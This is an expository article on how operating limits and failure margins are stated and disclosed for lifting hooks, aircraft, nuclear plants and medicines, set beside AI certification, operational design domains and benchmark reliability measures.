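# Published operating limits and failure margins in the certification and evaluation of AI systems

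## What operating limits and failure margins are

A steel lifting hook that breaks under a load of 5 tonnes may be rated for 1 tonne. The rating is an operating limit, a stated value of a condition of use (here, the load) that users must not exceed. Breaking is a failure mode, a distinct way in which a system stops doing what it should. The failure margin is the distance between an operating limit and the point at which a named failure begins or becomes unacceptably likely, which for this hook is 4 tonnes. Engineers often express that distance as a ratio, called the factor of safety or design factor, which here is 5 ÷ 1 = 5.

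Other industries use the same ideas under other names, such as stall speed in aviation. Regulators and developers now certify and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems too, some of them under general laws such as the EU AI Act. It is unclear how far limits and margins apply to these systems, and the hook example already shows much of the difficulty.

### Reading a hook's rating

The trade magazine ISHN gives the example of a hoist that breaks at 10,000 pounds. With a safety factor of 5:1, its operating limit, which the lifting trade calls the working load limit, is 2,000 pounds. The manufacturer sets that limit, but sometimes a public rule fixes the safety factor. According to the *Steel Erection eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, all rigging components must have a 5:1 safety factor when a crane raises several beams in one lift, and the manufacturer or a qualified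 rigger must certify the capacity.

The factor of 5 covers only breaking, but a hook can also bend open until the load slips out. Under the US rule on slings (the chains, ropes and straps that connect a load to a crane), eCFR's *§ 1910.184 Slings*, employers must take a sling out of service if its hook has cracked, has twisted more than 10 degrees, or has opened by more than 15 percent at its narrowest point. Kito Crosby's *Hooks & Swivels* (2025), a manufacturer's catalogue, sets a stricter limit on opening and warns users never to use a hook whose opening has widened at all. If the 1-tonne hook starts to bend open at 3 tonnes, its margin to opening is only 2 tonnes, although its margin to breaking is still 4. A buyer can't work out the margin to opening from the factor of 5.

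The number of lifts matters as well as the size of the load, since a hook may hold a load once and crack after thousands of lifts. The Crosby Group's *Hooks & Swivels* (2023) gives one alloy hook a fatigue rating of 20,000 cycles at 1.5 times the working load limit. For hooks under frequent or pulsating loads, Kito Crosby advises periodic inspection with magnetic particles or penetrating dye, which make fine cracks visible.

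Operating limits also depend on the surroundings. Employers who use alloy steel chain above 600 °F (about 315 °C) must lower its load limit as the maker recommends, and they must permanently retire chain that has been heated above 1,000 °F (about 540 °C). The same rule prohibits shock loading. According to ISHN, a working load limit is based on a uniform pull in a straight line. The set of conditions within the operating limits is called the operating envelope. The limits usually depend on one another, so a load inside the envelope at room temperature can be outside it next to a furnace.

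### The five parts of a complete statement

So a complete statement of a limit needs more than the number on the tag. It has five parts:

1. the condition that varies (for the hook, the load);
2. the limit on that condition (1 tonne);
3. the failure that lies beyond the limit (the hook breaks);
4. the distance from the limit to that failure (4 tonnes, or a factor of 5);
5. how somebody measured the distance, and with what confidence (say, by pulling twenty hooks of this design until they broke, the weakest of them at 5 tonnes).

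This list is meant for comparing rules and documents from industries that use different vocabularies. It is not taken from any standard or statute. A document that doesn't fully meet it is not necessarily bad, since it may serve another purpose.

Similar statements about the margin between an operating limit and failure can rest on very different measurements. Pulling a hook until it breaks shows the load at which it fails but destroys the hook, so a maker has to infer the failure load of the hooks it sells from others of the same design. A proof test is a nondestructive pull that checks construction and workmanship, and a maker can apply it to every item sold. The Crosby Group tests each of the alloy hooks just mentioned at 2.5 times its working load limit. A hook that passes has a factor of safety of at least 2.5 under that pull, but the test does not show whether it would have broken at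 2.6 times the limit or at 6.

The size of the overload varies too. *29 CFR 1926.251* sets the proof load for custom-made hooks on construction sites at 125 percent of the rated load, while the sling rule sets it at 200 percent of the rated capacity for welded end attachments on wire-rope slings. A supplier could truthfully describe all of these as proof-tested.

Hooks also break at different loads, which is why the definition of a failure margin includes the words "unacceptably likely". Let *p(x)* be the probability that a hook fails in the named way under load *x*, and *p\** the highest probability that a maker or regulator will accept. The failure point is the load at which *p(x)* first rises above *p\**, and the margin is that load minus the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 tonne, half of all hooks break by 5 tonnes, and one in a thousand breaks by 4. From the same test results, someone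 who accepts even odds of breaking will put the margin at 4 tonnes, while someone who accepts one chance in a thousand will put it at 3. A margin is therefore hard to interpret without its accepted probability, and two margins with different accepted probabilities are hard to compare.

### Who decides, and who learns of it

Pulling hooks apart is an evaluation, a test of what a system does. Certification is a formal decision, by a regulator or an authorised body, that a product meets stated requirements. An evaluation may or may not inform that decision. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) includes a procedure in which an outside "notified body" takes responsibility alongside the manufacturer. The manufacturer puts that body's identification number on the machine next to the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU requirements, and keeps the certificates available to national authorities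 for at least ten years.

Certification also applies to a specific system with a defined use. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of aviation, where authorities approve a particular vehicle design against specific airworthiness requirements. No standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle that might serve in any domain. This approach is hard to apply to an AI model that one customer uses for legal research and another for writing advertisements, unless someone certifies each use separately.

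Disclosure is the further step of giving information to a named audience, which may be the regulator, the operator or the public. Each audience may receive different information. The US sling rule requires a chain sling to carry a permanent tag showing its size, grade, rated capacity and reach, so the operator, who is the worker attaching the load, can read the limit. The tag need not show the breaking load. The employer must keep the certificate of the proof test and produce it for examination, so an inspector can check what the test was. The Crosby Group publishes a proof load and a fatigue rating in its catalogue, where members of the public can look them up.

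Knowing an operating limit, knowing the margin between that limit and failure, and disclosing either one are separate matters. A company may know its margin precisely but show it only to a regulator. Another may publish a limit in good faith with little idea of how far it is from failure. The operator of an AI system is often a deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than the developer that made it. For example, a hospital that buys a program for sorting emergency patients can act on a limit only if the developer has disclosed it to the hospital.

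### Systems that learned their behaviour

A thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees has that threshold written into it, where an engineer can read it. A program trained on a large set of labelled photographs to find pedestrians in camera images has no such written threshold. It is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Khlaaf writes that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. She also warns against adopting hardware safety methods wholesale, because they rely on measured rates of random failure in parts, while software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and recur until somebody changes the design.

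Suppose all the photographs showed sunny streets, and the pedestrian finder then has to work on a snowy night. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those on which its developers trained or tested it. It is the learned system's nearest equivalent to a hook being used outside its test conditions. Anyone can see snow, but a change of camera supplier might alter the images just as much for the program without the driver noticing.

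Engineers of automated vehicles call the conditions a system is meant for its operational design domain, or ODD. The standards body SAE International used "driving mode" in the first version of its driving-automation vocabulary, issued in January 2014, but later dropped the phrase as imprecise and too narrow. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed a system, including restrictions on weather, place and time of day. One of its examples is a driverless vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from an earlier edition of the SAE document.

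An ODD records the conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate. In a well-tested system, these may coincide with the operating envelope. But SAE International notes that a manufacturer may set the boundary for business reasons, such as expected revenue, rather than technical ones. For example, a robotaxi firm might limit its service to a city because its customers don't travel beyond it. The city boundary is then a valid operating limit, even though the system may be far from failing there. Of the five parts, an ODD supplies the conditions and the limits, so the failure, the distance and the measurement have to come from other sources.

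SAE International imposes no disclosure requirements in its taxonomy, but it expects users to learn a system's limitations through means such as the owner's manual. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) offers manufacturers common terms for describing their domains to transport authorities rather than to users.

A limit is also of little use if nothing detects when the system crosses it. SAE International gives the example of a motorway driving system that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the paint is faded for a short stretch, the system continues, using a digital map or the vehicle ahead as a guide. If the lines stay hidden for longer, it prompts the person in the vehicle to take over. A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that detects when a system is leaving its operating envelope and triggers a safe response.

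Khlaaf proposed extending the ODD from driving to AI in general. She argues that without a defined envelope, the risks of general-purpose models are intractable to assess because the models have too many possible applications. Her categories include the field of application, the people involved, how data enter and leave the system, the protected characteristics of those it affects, and the assets at stake. These give an assessor a starting point, but a margin is harder to state for them than for a hook. A hook's distance from failure can be given in tonnes because load runs along a scale, whereas "law" and "journalism", two of her fields of application, lie on no scale, and it is not obvious what unit would measure their distance from a failure.

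### What a benchmark score leaves out

AI developers commonly report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks the system completed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe such averages as the dominant way of evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing code or managing a database. They object that an average cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

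Their measure of consistency illustrates the objection. Testers run each task several times, take the success rate *p* on that task, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Suppose two agents both score 50 percent on a set of ten tasks. One always completes the same five and always fails the other five, so *p* is 1 or 0 for every task and its consistency is 1. The other completes every task on half of its attempts, so *p* is one half for every task and its consistency is 0. Users of the first agent can learn which five tasks to avoid, which amounts to setting an operating limit, but users of the second can't do this because it is equally likely to fail any of the ten.

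An average also counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted file as the same failure. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score the severity of violations separately. They also rerun the tasks with reworded instructions, rearranged data or failing tools, and divide the new success rate by the old one. A result of 0.8 means that the success rate fell by a fifth. This ratio is closer to a margin than a plain score is, but it compares only two conditions and does not locate the point where failures begin.

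A hook that has just held 2.5 tonnes can be trusted to hold 1 tonne. The same inference is not safe for a learned system, which may pass a hard test and fail one that looks easier to a person. A benchmark score gives a system's success rate on a test, but not where or how the system begins to fail. Do the rules and tests that apply to AI systems require that information? And does a system that learned its behaviour from data have limits that can be stated in five parts?

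## What aviation rules require to be measured and published

The rules for certifying large aeroplanes are a useful comparison for the rules on AI because they cover nearly everything in the five-part statement. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) version, CS-25, has mostly the same section numbers and very similar requirements. Under both, pilots receive the limits and some facts about failure, while most of the test results stay with the manufacturer and the regulator.

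### How a limit gets into the flight manual

The basic rule, *§ 25.1501* (reproduced by CustomsMobile), requires the manufacturer to establish every operating limitation necessary for safe operation and make it available to the crew. EASA's *CS 25.1501 General* contains the same duty and adds that the limitations should be only those within a flight crew's competence to observe. A pilot can monitor airspeed but not the stress in a wing bolt, so the manufacturer has to convert a stress limit into a limit on speed, weight or manoeuvring.

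Manufacturers can't publish a limit that goes beyond what they have shown. eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards*, the current US text, caps an aeroplane's maximum weight at the lowest of the weight the manufacturer selected, the highest weight at which it showed compliance with the structural and flight requirements, and the highest weight at which it met the noise rules. If an aeroplane passes the structural and flight tests at 80 tonnes and the noise test at 78, but the manufacturer selects 75, the limit is 75 tonnes, and a pilot can't tell from that number that the aeroplane passed the structural tests at 80. European guidance allows manufacturers to list a separate weight for each constraint but doesn't require it. The city boundary of a robotaxi service likewise doesn't show whether the cars could have driven beyond it.

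If a speed limit varies with weight, altitude or load distribution, the manufacturer must establish a limit for each critical combination of these factors, according to CustomsMobile's *Operating Limitations*. Charts of these limits show the aeroplane's operating envelope.

The manufacturer must supply all of this with every aeroplane in the Airplane Flight Manual, which sections 25.1581 to 25.1587 govern. EASA's *CS 25.1581 General* divides the European manual into limitations, operating procedures and performance data. The limitations must be in mandatory language, and the manufacturer must keep the regulator-approved pages separate from the rest. Many airline crews work mainly from a separate operating manual, which contains checklists and system descriptions, so the approved manual has become more of a reference document.

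The manual distinguishes limits from demonstrated values. Test pilots land in a crosswind to show that the aeroplane stays controllable. If they judge that wind to be the most the aeroplane can handle, it becomes a limit. Otherwise, the manufacturer may print it in another section as a demonstrated value. A demonstrated value of 30 knots shows that the aeroplane coped with that wind but not whether it could handle 35 knots, just as a proof test on a lifting hook shows only that the hook held the test load.

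The FAA and EASA publish type certificate data sheets online. A type certificate is the regulator's approval of a design, and its data sheet lists the approved engines, the main speed and weight limits, the permitted range for the centre of gravity and the minimum crew. The sheet also names the version of the rules that the design had to meet, with any exemptions and special conditions. It does not normally include the tests behind the limits.

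### The stall margin in numbers

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and the airflow separates, reducing lift. In steady flight this happens when the aeroplane gets too slow. The rules therefore set minimum speeds as multiples of a reference stall speed, which the manufacturer must measure.

Test pilots begin in straight flight with the engines idling, at a speed 13 to 30 percent above the reference stall speed. They then raise the nose so that the aeroplane slows by no more than one knot per second. Instruments record the speed and the load factor *n*, the ratio of lift to weight. From these, engineers calculate the lift coefficient, which measures how much lift the wing produces for its area and for the pressure of the oncoming air. They note the speed *V* at which the coefficient first reaches its maximum. Since the wing may be carrying slightly less than the full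 weight at that moment, they correct for the difference:

reference stall speed = *V* / √*n*

If the lift coefficient peaks at 97 knots with a load factor of 0.94, the lowest reference stall speed the manufacturer may use is 97 / √0.94, or about 100 knots. The manufacturer must measure it with the centre of gravity in the position that gives the highest stall speed.

Section 25.125 requires a landing approach speed of at least 1.23 times the reference stall speed. For an aeroplane with a reference stall speed of 100 knots, that is 123 knots, which leaves a margin of at least 23 knots in straight flight. The margin shrinks in a turn because the wing has to produce enough lift to turn the aeroplane as well as hold it up. At a bank angle of 40 degrees, the stall speed rises to 100 / √cos 40°, or about 114 knots, which leaves only about 9 knots at the minimum approach speed. For this reason,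 the rules also require that the aeroplane can make a 40-degree banked turn at its approach speed without setting off the stall warning. The FAA derived that angle by adding 15 degrees for gusts and imprecise flying to the 25 degrees it thought pilots needed (*1-g Stall Speed as the Basis for Compliance With Part 25*, 2002).

Section 25.207, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, also sets a margin for the stall warning, which must begin at least 5 knots or 5 percent, whichever is more, above the speed at which the pilot identifies the stall. On many swept-wing aeroplanes, the speed keeps falling after lift has peaked, so an aeroplane with a reference stall speed of 100 knots may show clear signs of a stall, such as a dropping nose, only at 94 knots. A warning 5 knots above that would begin at 99 knots, below the reference stall speed. To cover this case, a further requirement says that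 in straight flight with idling engines, the warning must begin at least 3 knots or 3 percent above the reference stall speed, which is 103 knots in this example.

The present method dates from 2002. Before then, the reference was the lowest speed the aeroplane reached during the stall test, and the approach speed had to be at least 1.3 times that speed. Suppose a wing can carry the full weight down to 100 knots. If the test reached 94 knots, the old rule gave a minimum approach speed of 122 knots. If a different technique brought the test speed down to 88 knots, the minimum fell to 114 knots, although the wing was the same. The fixed factor therefore did not guarantee a consistent margin above the speed at which the wing could no longer carry the weight. The FAA objected that the old reference varied with the pilot's technique and could produce unreasonably low operating speeds. It adopted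 the new reference and cut the multiplying factors by about 6 percent, which left the minimum speeds of most existing aeroplanes roughly unchanged.

None of these factors comes with an accepted probability of stalling. The FAA justified them mainly by service experience. Applying the old factors to the new reference speed would have raised minimum speeds and might have forced airlines to carry less on some flights, without adding enough safety to justify the cost. The FAA used similar reasoning to set the warning margin. Keeping the former 7 knots would have raised operating speeds, while keeping the former warning speed would have left a margin of only one or two knots above the new reference speed. The FAA called 3 knots a reasonable balance.

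One commenter on the proposal wanted to keep all 7 knots. Another argued that an early warning would stop pilots from using the slowest controllable speeds, which they might need to escape a sudden change of wind. The FAA answered that such winds called for a larger margin, if anything. The public record contains the reasons for the margin and the objections to it, but no calculation of how often a pilot will use it up.

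### Limit load, ultimate load and broken wings

The rules for structural strength start from the limit load, the highest load expected in service. For most large aeroplanes in a pull-up or a steep turn, this corresponds to a load factor of at least 2.5, meaning that the wings carry at least two and a half times the aeroplane's weight. Section 25.303 sets a factor of safety of 1.5, unless another rule specifies a different one. Multiplying the limit load by this factor gives the ultimate load, which corresponds to 3.75 times the aeroplane's weight for a pull-up with a load factor of 2.5.

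Section 25.305 defines failure differently at each load. At the limit load, the structure must not suffer harmful permanent deformation. At the ultimate load, it may deform permanently but must hold for at least three seconds without failing. The factor of 1.5 therefore guarantees a margin against collapse but not against permanent deformation, which may begin just above the limit load. The lifting hook's factor of 5 also guaranteed no margin against permanent deformation.

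Aviation rules require a wing to withstand 1.5 times its limit load. In January 1995 Boeing pulled a 777 test wing upwards until it broke, at about 1.54 times the limit load. In February 2006 an Airbus A380 test wing broke at about 1.45 times the limit load, some 3 percent short of the requirement. Airbus reinforced the structure and used analysis, corrected with the test results, to show that the modified wing would reach 1.5. EASA certified the aeroplane that December.

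Each of these tests broke a single airframe, and the strength of other wings of the same design will vary. The rules account for part of this variation by limiting the material strength that engineers may assume. If the failure of one part would cause a component to lose its structural integrity, section 25.613 requires a strength that 99 percent of the material will exceed, with 95 percent confidence. If other parts can take over the load, 90 percent is enough, with the same confidence. Unlike the stall factors, these requirements include an accepted probability, although it applies to the material and not to the finished wing.

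Pilots receive only the limit load factors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maneuvering flight load factors* (2024) bars the crew's limits from exceeding the structure's limit load factors, and section 25.1583, in the copy on CustomsMobile, requires the manufacturer to furnish the positive limit load factors. A pilot who knows the public safety factor of 1.5 can work out the required ultimate load, but the manual need not give the load at which the test wing broke.

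A load or speed limit can also mislead a crew that doesn't know which control movements it covers. Manuals give a manoeuvring speed, below which a pilot may fully apply a single control. EASA wants the manual to warn, where the design calls for it, that rapid and large alternating control movements can break the structure at any speed, even below the manoeuvring speed. Without the warning, a pilot could reasonably assume that any control movement below that speed is safe.

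### The one-in-a-billion target

Section 25.1309 sets probability requirements for systems because the failure of a flight-control computer, unlike a load or a speed, does not fall along a scale. The requirements apply to failure conditions, which are the effects of one or more failures on the aeroplane and the people in it. A catastrophic failure condition, which would normally destroy the aeroplane and kill many of those on board, must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause it. FAA and EASA guidance puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour.

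The target applies to each failure condition separately, and the European guidance derives it from historical accident rates. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes occurred about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them involved failures of aircraft systems, which gives one such accident per ten million hours. The guidance assumes that an aeroplane has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, so an equal share for each is one per billion flight hours. An aeroplane with a thousand such conditions, each exactly at the target, would have ten times the intended risk.

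No manufacturer can confirm such a rate by flying, because a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of flying. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Suppose a function is lost only if two computers both fail during a one-hour flight, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing the function is 1 in 10 billion, which meets the target. But if one failure in a thousand comes from a shared cause that disables both computers, such as a flooded equipment bay, the probability rises to about 1 in 100 million and misses the target by a factor of ten. The result depends heavily on the evidence for independence, which readers cannot judge from the final number alone.

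Software does not fit this calculation because its faults are systematic, as Khlaaf pointed out. Regulators instead accept evidence that the developer specified, reviewed and tested the program rigorously, and they require more rigor when a software error would have worse consequences. This approach depends on written requirements that engineers can trace into the code, which is one reason EASA and the FAA are working on separate guidance for machine learning.

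The manufacturer's engineers write the system safety assessment that contains this reasoning. The regulator reviews it, or delegates parts of the review to company employees authorised to act on its behalf. The assessment is not included in the flight manual or the public data sheet. Airlines receive some of its results in other forms, such as mandatory inspections at fixed intervals to find hidden faults. Pilots get alerts and emergency procedures. The public can look up the target but cannot check the calculation for a particular aeroplane.

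### Who can work out the margin

These examples suggest a simple reading of the rules, in which the limit is published in the manual, the minimum margin is set by a public rule, and the detailed failure data is kept by the manufacturer and regulator. The table compares this reading with five kinds of failure.

| Failure | What the crew receives | Source of the minimum margin | What the crew need not receive |
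|---|---|---|---|
| Wing breaks | Limit load factors | Design rule: 1.5 times | Load at which the test wing broke |
| Catastrophic system failure | Alerts, procedures | Guidance: about one in a billion per flight hour, for each condition | Safety assessment |
| Stall on approach | Approach speeds and stall speeds | Design rule: 1.23 times | Full flight-test records |
| Aeroplane overruns the runway | Landing distances | Largely operating rules for airlines | Full flight-test records |
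| Loss of control in a crosswind | Highest wind demonstrated | None, only a minimum wind to demonstrate | Wind at which control fails, which may be unknown |

The reading fits the wing well. It also fits system failures, except that the crew has no numerical limit to observe. It is wrong about the stall, because EASA expects the manual to give the stall speeds from certification and the conditions in which they apply. A pilot can compare them with the approach speed and calculate the actual margin, which may be larger than the rule requires. The crew learns this point of failure because pilots can approach a stall through ordinary mistakes on an ordinary flight, and knowing the stall speed helps them keep clear of it.

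The landing distances that manufacturers derive from certification tests are close to the shortest the aeroplane can achieve, so it would be dangerous to treat them as operating limits with a margin already built in. EASA wants the manual to emphasise that crews need to add a margin, and rules for airlines require one. A US airline planning a flight in a jet must generally show that the aeroplane could stop within 60 percent of the runway at its destination. If the manual gives a landing distance of 1,500 metres, the runway has to be at least 2,500 metres long.

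The US rules require a demonstration in a crosswind of at least 20 to 25 knots, depending on the stall speed, but they don't require the manufacturer to find the wind at which control is lost. The margin between the demonstrated crosswind and loss of control may therefore be unknown, even to the regulator.

The confidentiality of test results also varies. Boeing publicised the 777 test, and the A380 result became public as well, although nothing in Part 25 obliged either company to announce the load at which its wing broke. The rules guarantee only that the crew gets the operating limits and that anyone can look up the required safety factor. An outsider can therefore know the smallest margin the regulator will accept for a wing, even if the actual margin stays private. A similar arrangement for AI would need a public rule that sets the factor.

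### Aeroplanes that enforce their own limits

A limit in a manual works only if the pilot follows it, so large aeroplanes carry devices that detect when the aircraft is nearing some of the same limits in flight. Two of these, the stick shaker and the stick pusher, together act much like a runtime monitor. The shaker vibrates the control column as a stall approaches, and the pusher goes further and lowers the nose.

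On an airplane with a stick pusher, the reference stall speed must be at least 2 knots or 2 percent above the speed at which the pusher operates. If the pusher operates at 98 knots, the reference speed can be no lower than 100 knots, and the stall warning must begin before the airplane slows below 103 knots. The FAA's original proposal did not include this extra margin. The agency added it after a commenter pointed out that designing a pusher to operate reliably when needed makes it harder to prevent it from operating when it isn't needed. Flying closer to the speed at which the pusher operates makes both a failure to operate and an unwanted push more likely, and an unwanted push near the ground can be very dangerous.

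Flight envelope protection builds limits into the flight controls. On the Airbus A320 and its successors, the pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers keep the wing below its stalling angle and the load factor within structural limits, even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the aeroplane nears a limit, but a pilot who pulls or pushes hard enough can still exceed it.

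Such systems stopped pilots from slowing the aeroplane to the speed that the old stall test was supposed to record. The FAA responded with special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the general rules did not foresee. It based the reference speed for these aeroplanes on the lowest speed at which the wing can support the full weight. Years later, it extended this method to all large aeroplanes.

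When flight computers enforce the operating limits, part of the risk moves from the pilot to the system. The protection depends on sensors that measure speed and the angle of the airflow, so the safety assessment has to cover failure of the protection itself. If the computers lose reliable data, an Airbus reverts to a mode with fewer protections, in which the pilot can stall it. The crew then needs the published speeds again, possibly after years in which the computers made them seem unnecessary.

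The icing rules require evidence about how an aeroplane behaves outside its approved envelope, on the assumption that some crews will leave it by accident. A manufacturer may decide not to seek approval for flight in the unusually large freezing droplets that Appendix O of Part 25 describes. It must still show that the aeroplane meets most of the flight requirements in them, so that a crew that enters such conditions can get out safely.

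### What happens to limits when a design changes

Approval covers a particular design, so a significant change requires reassessing the limits it affects. Old rules for the Douglas DC-3, still at the start of Part 25, require more evidence for larger changes. Owners may raise the take-off power of each engine from 1,200 horsepower to up to 1,350 if this does not harm how the aeroplane flies. Beyond 1,350 horsepower, they must show compliance with specified requirements for flight characteristics and ground handling. An increase in maximum weight also requires an approved flight manual with the new performance information.

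A change to an aeroplane can add an operating limit as well as alter an existing one. The US rules relax some cabin requirements for airliners converted to private use, for example by permitting doors between the seats and the emergency exits. In return, the aeroplane may carry no more than 60 passengers and may not operate for hire. The passenger limit may have to appear both in the manual and on signs at the boarding doors. Before the aeroplane returns to airline service, the owner must bring it back into full compliance with the rules for that service.

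A company that modifies another company's aeroplane usually obtains a supplemental type certificate. It must also give the crew the new information, usually in a supplement to the flight manual that overrides or extends the original pages. EASA requires applicants to submit these supplements for approval and, in its guidance, asks them to mark what has changed on every revised page. An approved list names the secondary parts that an aeroplane may fly without, and normally gives the amount that the operator must deduct from the weight limit for each missing part.

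A manufacturer that modifies an existing type does not always have to show that the whole aeroplane meets the newest rules. Parts that the change doesn't affect may keep their earlier certification basis, and so may some affected parts if meeting the latest rules would be impractical or would add little to safety. The Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, entered service under an amended type certificate first issued in 1967. The public data sheet shows which version of the rules applies to each model, so an outsider can see how old the requirements are. But an outsider cannot judge whether the manufacturer correctly identified everything the change affected, because that requires the safety assessment, which is not public.

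## How nuclear, medicine, electronics and rail rules state limits

Flight manuals give crews an aeroplane's limits and, for a stall, the point of failure. Nuclear plants, medicines, microchips and railway signals also have written limits, but the rules differ between fields on how much the user learns about what happens beyond those limits.

### Nuclear plants

Every US nuclear power plant has technical specifications, a set of limits attached to its operating licence. *Technical specifications*, section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines several kinds of limit, which work like nested boundaries. The safety limit is the outermost. It applies to a measurement such as pressure and protects the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. The limiting safety system setting lies inside it. This is the value at which an automatic device acts, and the device must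 correct the problem before the plant reaches the safety limit. The limiting conditions for operation are the innermost and state the minimum that equipment must be able to do while the plant runs.

In a pressurised water reactor, high pressure stops the water around the core from boiling. The Salem Study System's *TS 2.0 — Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, a draft set of unofficial study notes for a plant in New Jersey, gives the safety limit for this pressure as 2,735 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure. Such plants normally run at about 2,235 psi and begin to shut down automatically at about 2,385. The safety limit is about 10 percent above the design pressure of 2,485 psi. Before the first start-up, engineers test the system at about 3,107 psi, or 125 percent of the design pressure. The safety limit is therefore some 370 psi below a pressure the system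 has already held, though the test doesn't show at what pressure the system would burst.

The gap between the automatic shutdown setting and the safety limit must cover delays and measurement errors. Suppose that in the fastest accident the pressure rises by 50 psi per second, that the shutdown takes 3 seconds to stop the rise, and that the gauge may read 40 psi too low. The setting must then be at least 3 × 50 + 40 = 190 psi below the safety limit of 2,735 psi, so no higher than 2,545 psi. Anyone designing a runtime monitor needs a similar calculation, which requires an estimate of how fast conditions can get worse.

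A nuclear plant's operating limits come from its safety analysis, which calculates how the plant would behave in specified accidents. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psi, and the limit in the technical specifications is therefore also 1,325 psi. This limit adds no margin, so any margin has to come from cautious assumptions in the analysis and from the strength of the equipment.

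The rule also has criteria for which items need a limiting condition. It requires one for instruments that detect damage to the coolant system, starting conditions that the accident analysis assumes, equipment that would limit an accident, and anything else that operating experience or a risk calculation has shown to be significant for public safety.

An operator who exceeds a safety limit must shut down the reactor, notify the NRC, investigate the cause and wait for permission to restart. Under the Salem notes, the operator of a running reactor has one hour to bring it to hot standby with the pressure back within the limit. If the reactor is already shut down, the operator has five minutes to reduce the pressure, since cooler steel is more brittle. If the automatic protection doesn't work as required, the operator must take appropriate action, which may include a shutdown, and report the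 fault.

An unmet limiting condition leaves the operator more choice. The NRC explained in a 1980 letter to plant operators that these conditions generally require every redundant part of a safety system to work, so that a single failure can't disable the system. If one of two emergency pumps breaks, the specifications might allow 72 hours to repair it before the plant has to shut down. During that time the other pump can still do the job, but it has no backup. The operator may therefore run the plant with less margin for a fixed time, much as an airline may fly with certain secondary parts missing.

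Stopping isn't always the safest response. If a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel exceeds a safety limit, the operator must take the corrective action in the specifications or shut down the affected process, unless doing so would further reduce the margin of safety.

The public can read the limits. The NRC's *Renewed Operating License No. DPR-40*, issued to the Omaha Public Power District, is online with its technical specifications attached. Applicants must also file a summary of the reasons for their specifications, known as the bases, although these don't become part of the specifications. The NRC publishes model bases too, and its *Standard Technical Specifications* (2005) has separate entries for the core limits and the pressure limit. An outsider can often find out why a limit has its value, which a flight manual rarely explains.

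Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a newer set of reactor rules, defines an operating limit as one whose violation could stop the plant from performing a required safety function. This definition doesn't require the failure to happen at a particular pressure or temperature.

### Medicines

The safe dose of a drug depends on who takes it, and for some drugs, such as the bipolar disorder treatment lithium, the gap between effective and toxic concentrations is narrow. In the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2018 label for lithium, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the target during a manic episode is 0.8 to 1.2 milliequivalents per litre of blood serum (mEq/L), and toxic concentrations begin at 1.5 mEq/L. At the top of the target range, the margin is 0.3 mEq/L, or a factor of 1.25.

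For long-term treatment, the target range for lithium ends at 1.0 mEq/L, which gives a factor of 1.5, the same as for an aeroplane's wing. The protection is very different, however, because patients who are unusually sensitive to lithium may show signs of poisoning within the target range, which leaves them no margin. Older patients may also react at levels that others tolerate.

Doctors also control the dose, not the concentration. At a steady dose, the concentration is inversely proportional to clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug. If dehydration or another medicine cuts a patient's clearance by a third, a concentration of 1.0 mEq/L will rise to 1.0 ÷ ⅔ = 1.5 mEq/L on the same dose. The label therefore recommends new blood tests after a change in dose or medication, during another illness, and after a marked change in exercise habits. Blood testing is in effect the runtime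 monitor, and the label's boxed warning, a notice reserved for serious risks, advises that prompt testing should be available before treatment starts.

Pharmacologists summarise the gap between benefit and harm as the therapeutic index. One common version divides the dose that is toxic to half of a population by the dose that works for half:

therapeutic index = TD50 / ED50

If a drug works for half of patients at 10 mg and poisons half at 40 mg, its index is 4. But suppose it takes 30 mg to help 99 percent of patients, while 20 mg already poisons 1 percent. Then no single dose helps 99 percent of patients and poisons fewer than 1 percent. The index doesn't show this because it compares only the doses that affect half of patients. The hook's margin also depended on the accepted probability of breaking.

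With some drugs, doctors can adjust the limit to the patient. Digoxin, a heart drug, leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. The 2024 label for its injected form, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, gives a formula for the daily dose:

daily dose = loading dose × (14 + creatinine clearance / 5) / 100

Creatinine clearance measures how well the kidneys filter the blood, in millilitres per minute. For a 70-kg adult with a loading dose of 10 micrograms per kilogram (700 micrograms in total), the recommended daily dose is 34% of the loading dose, or 238 micrograms, at a clearance of 100, and 16%, or 112 micrograms, at a clearance of 10. The normal dose for the first patient is more than twice the recommended dose for the second.

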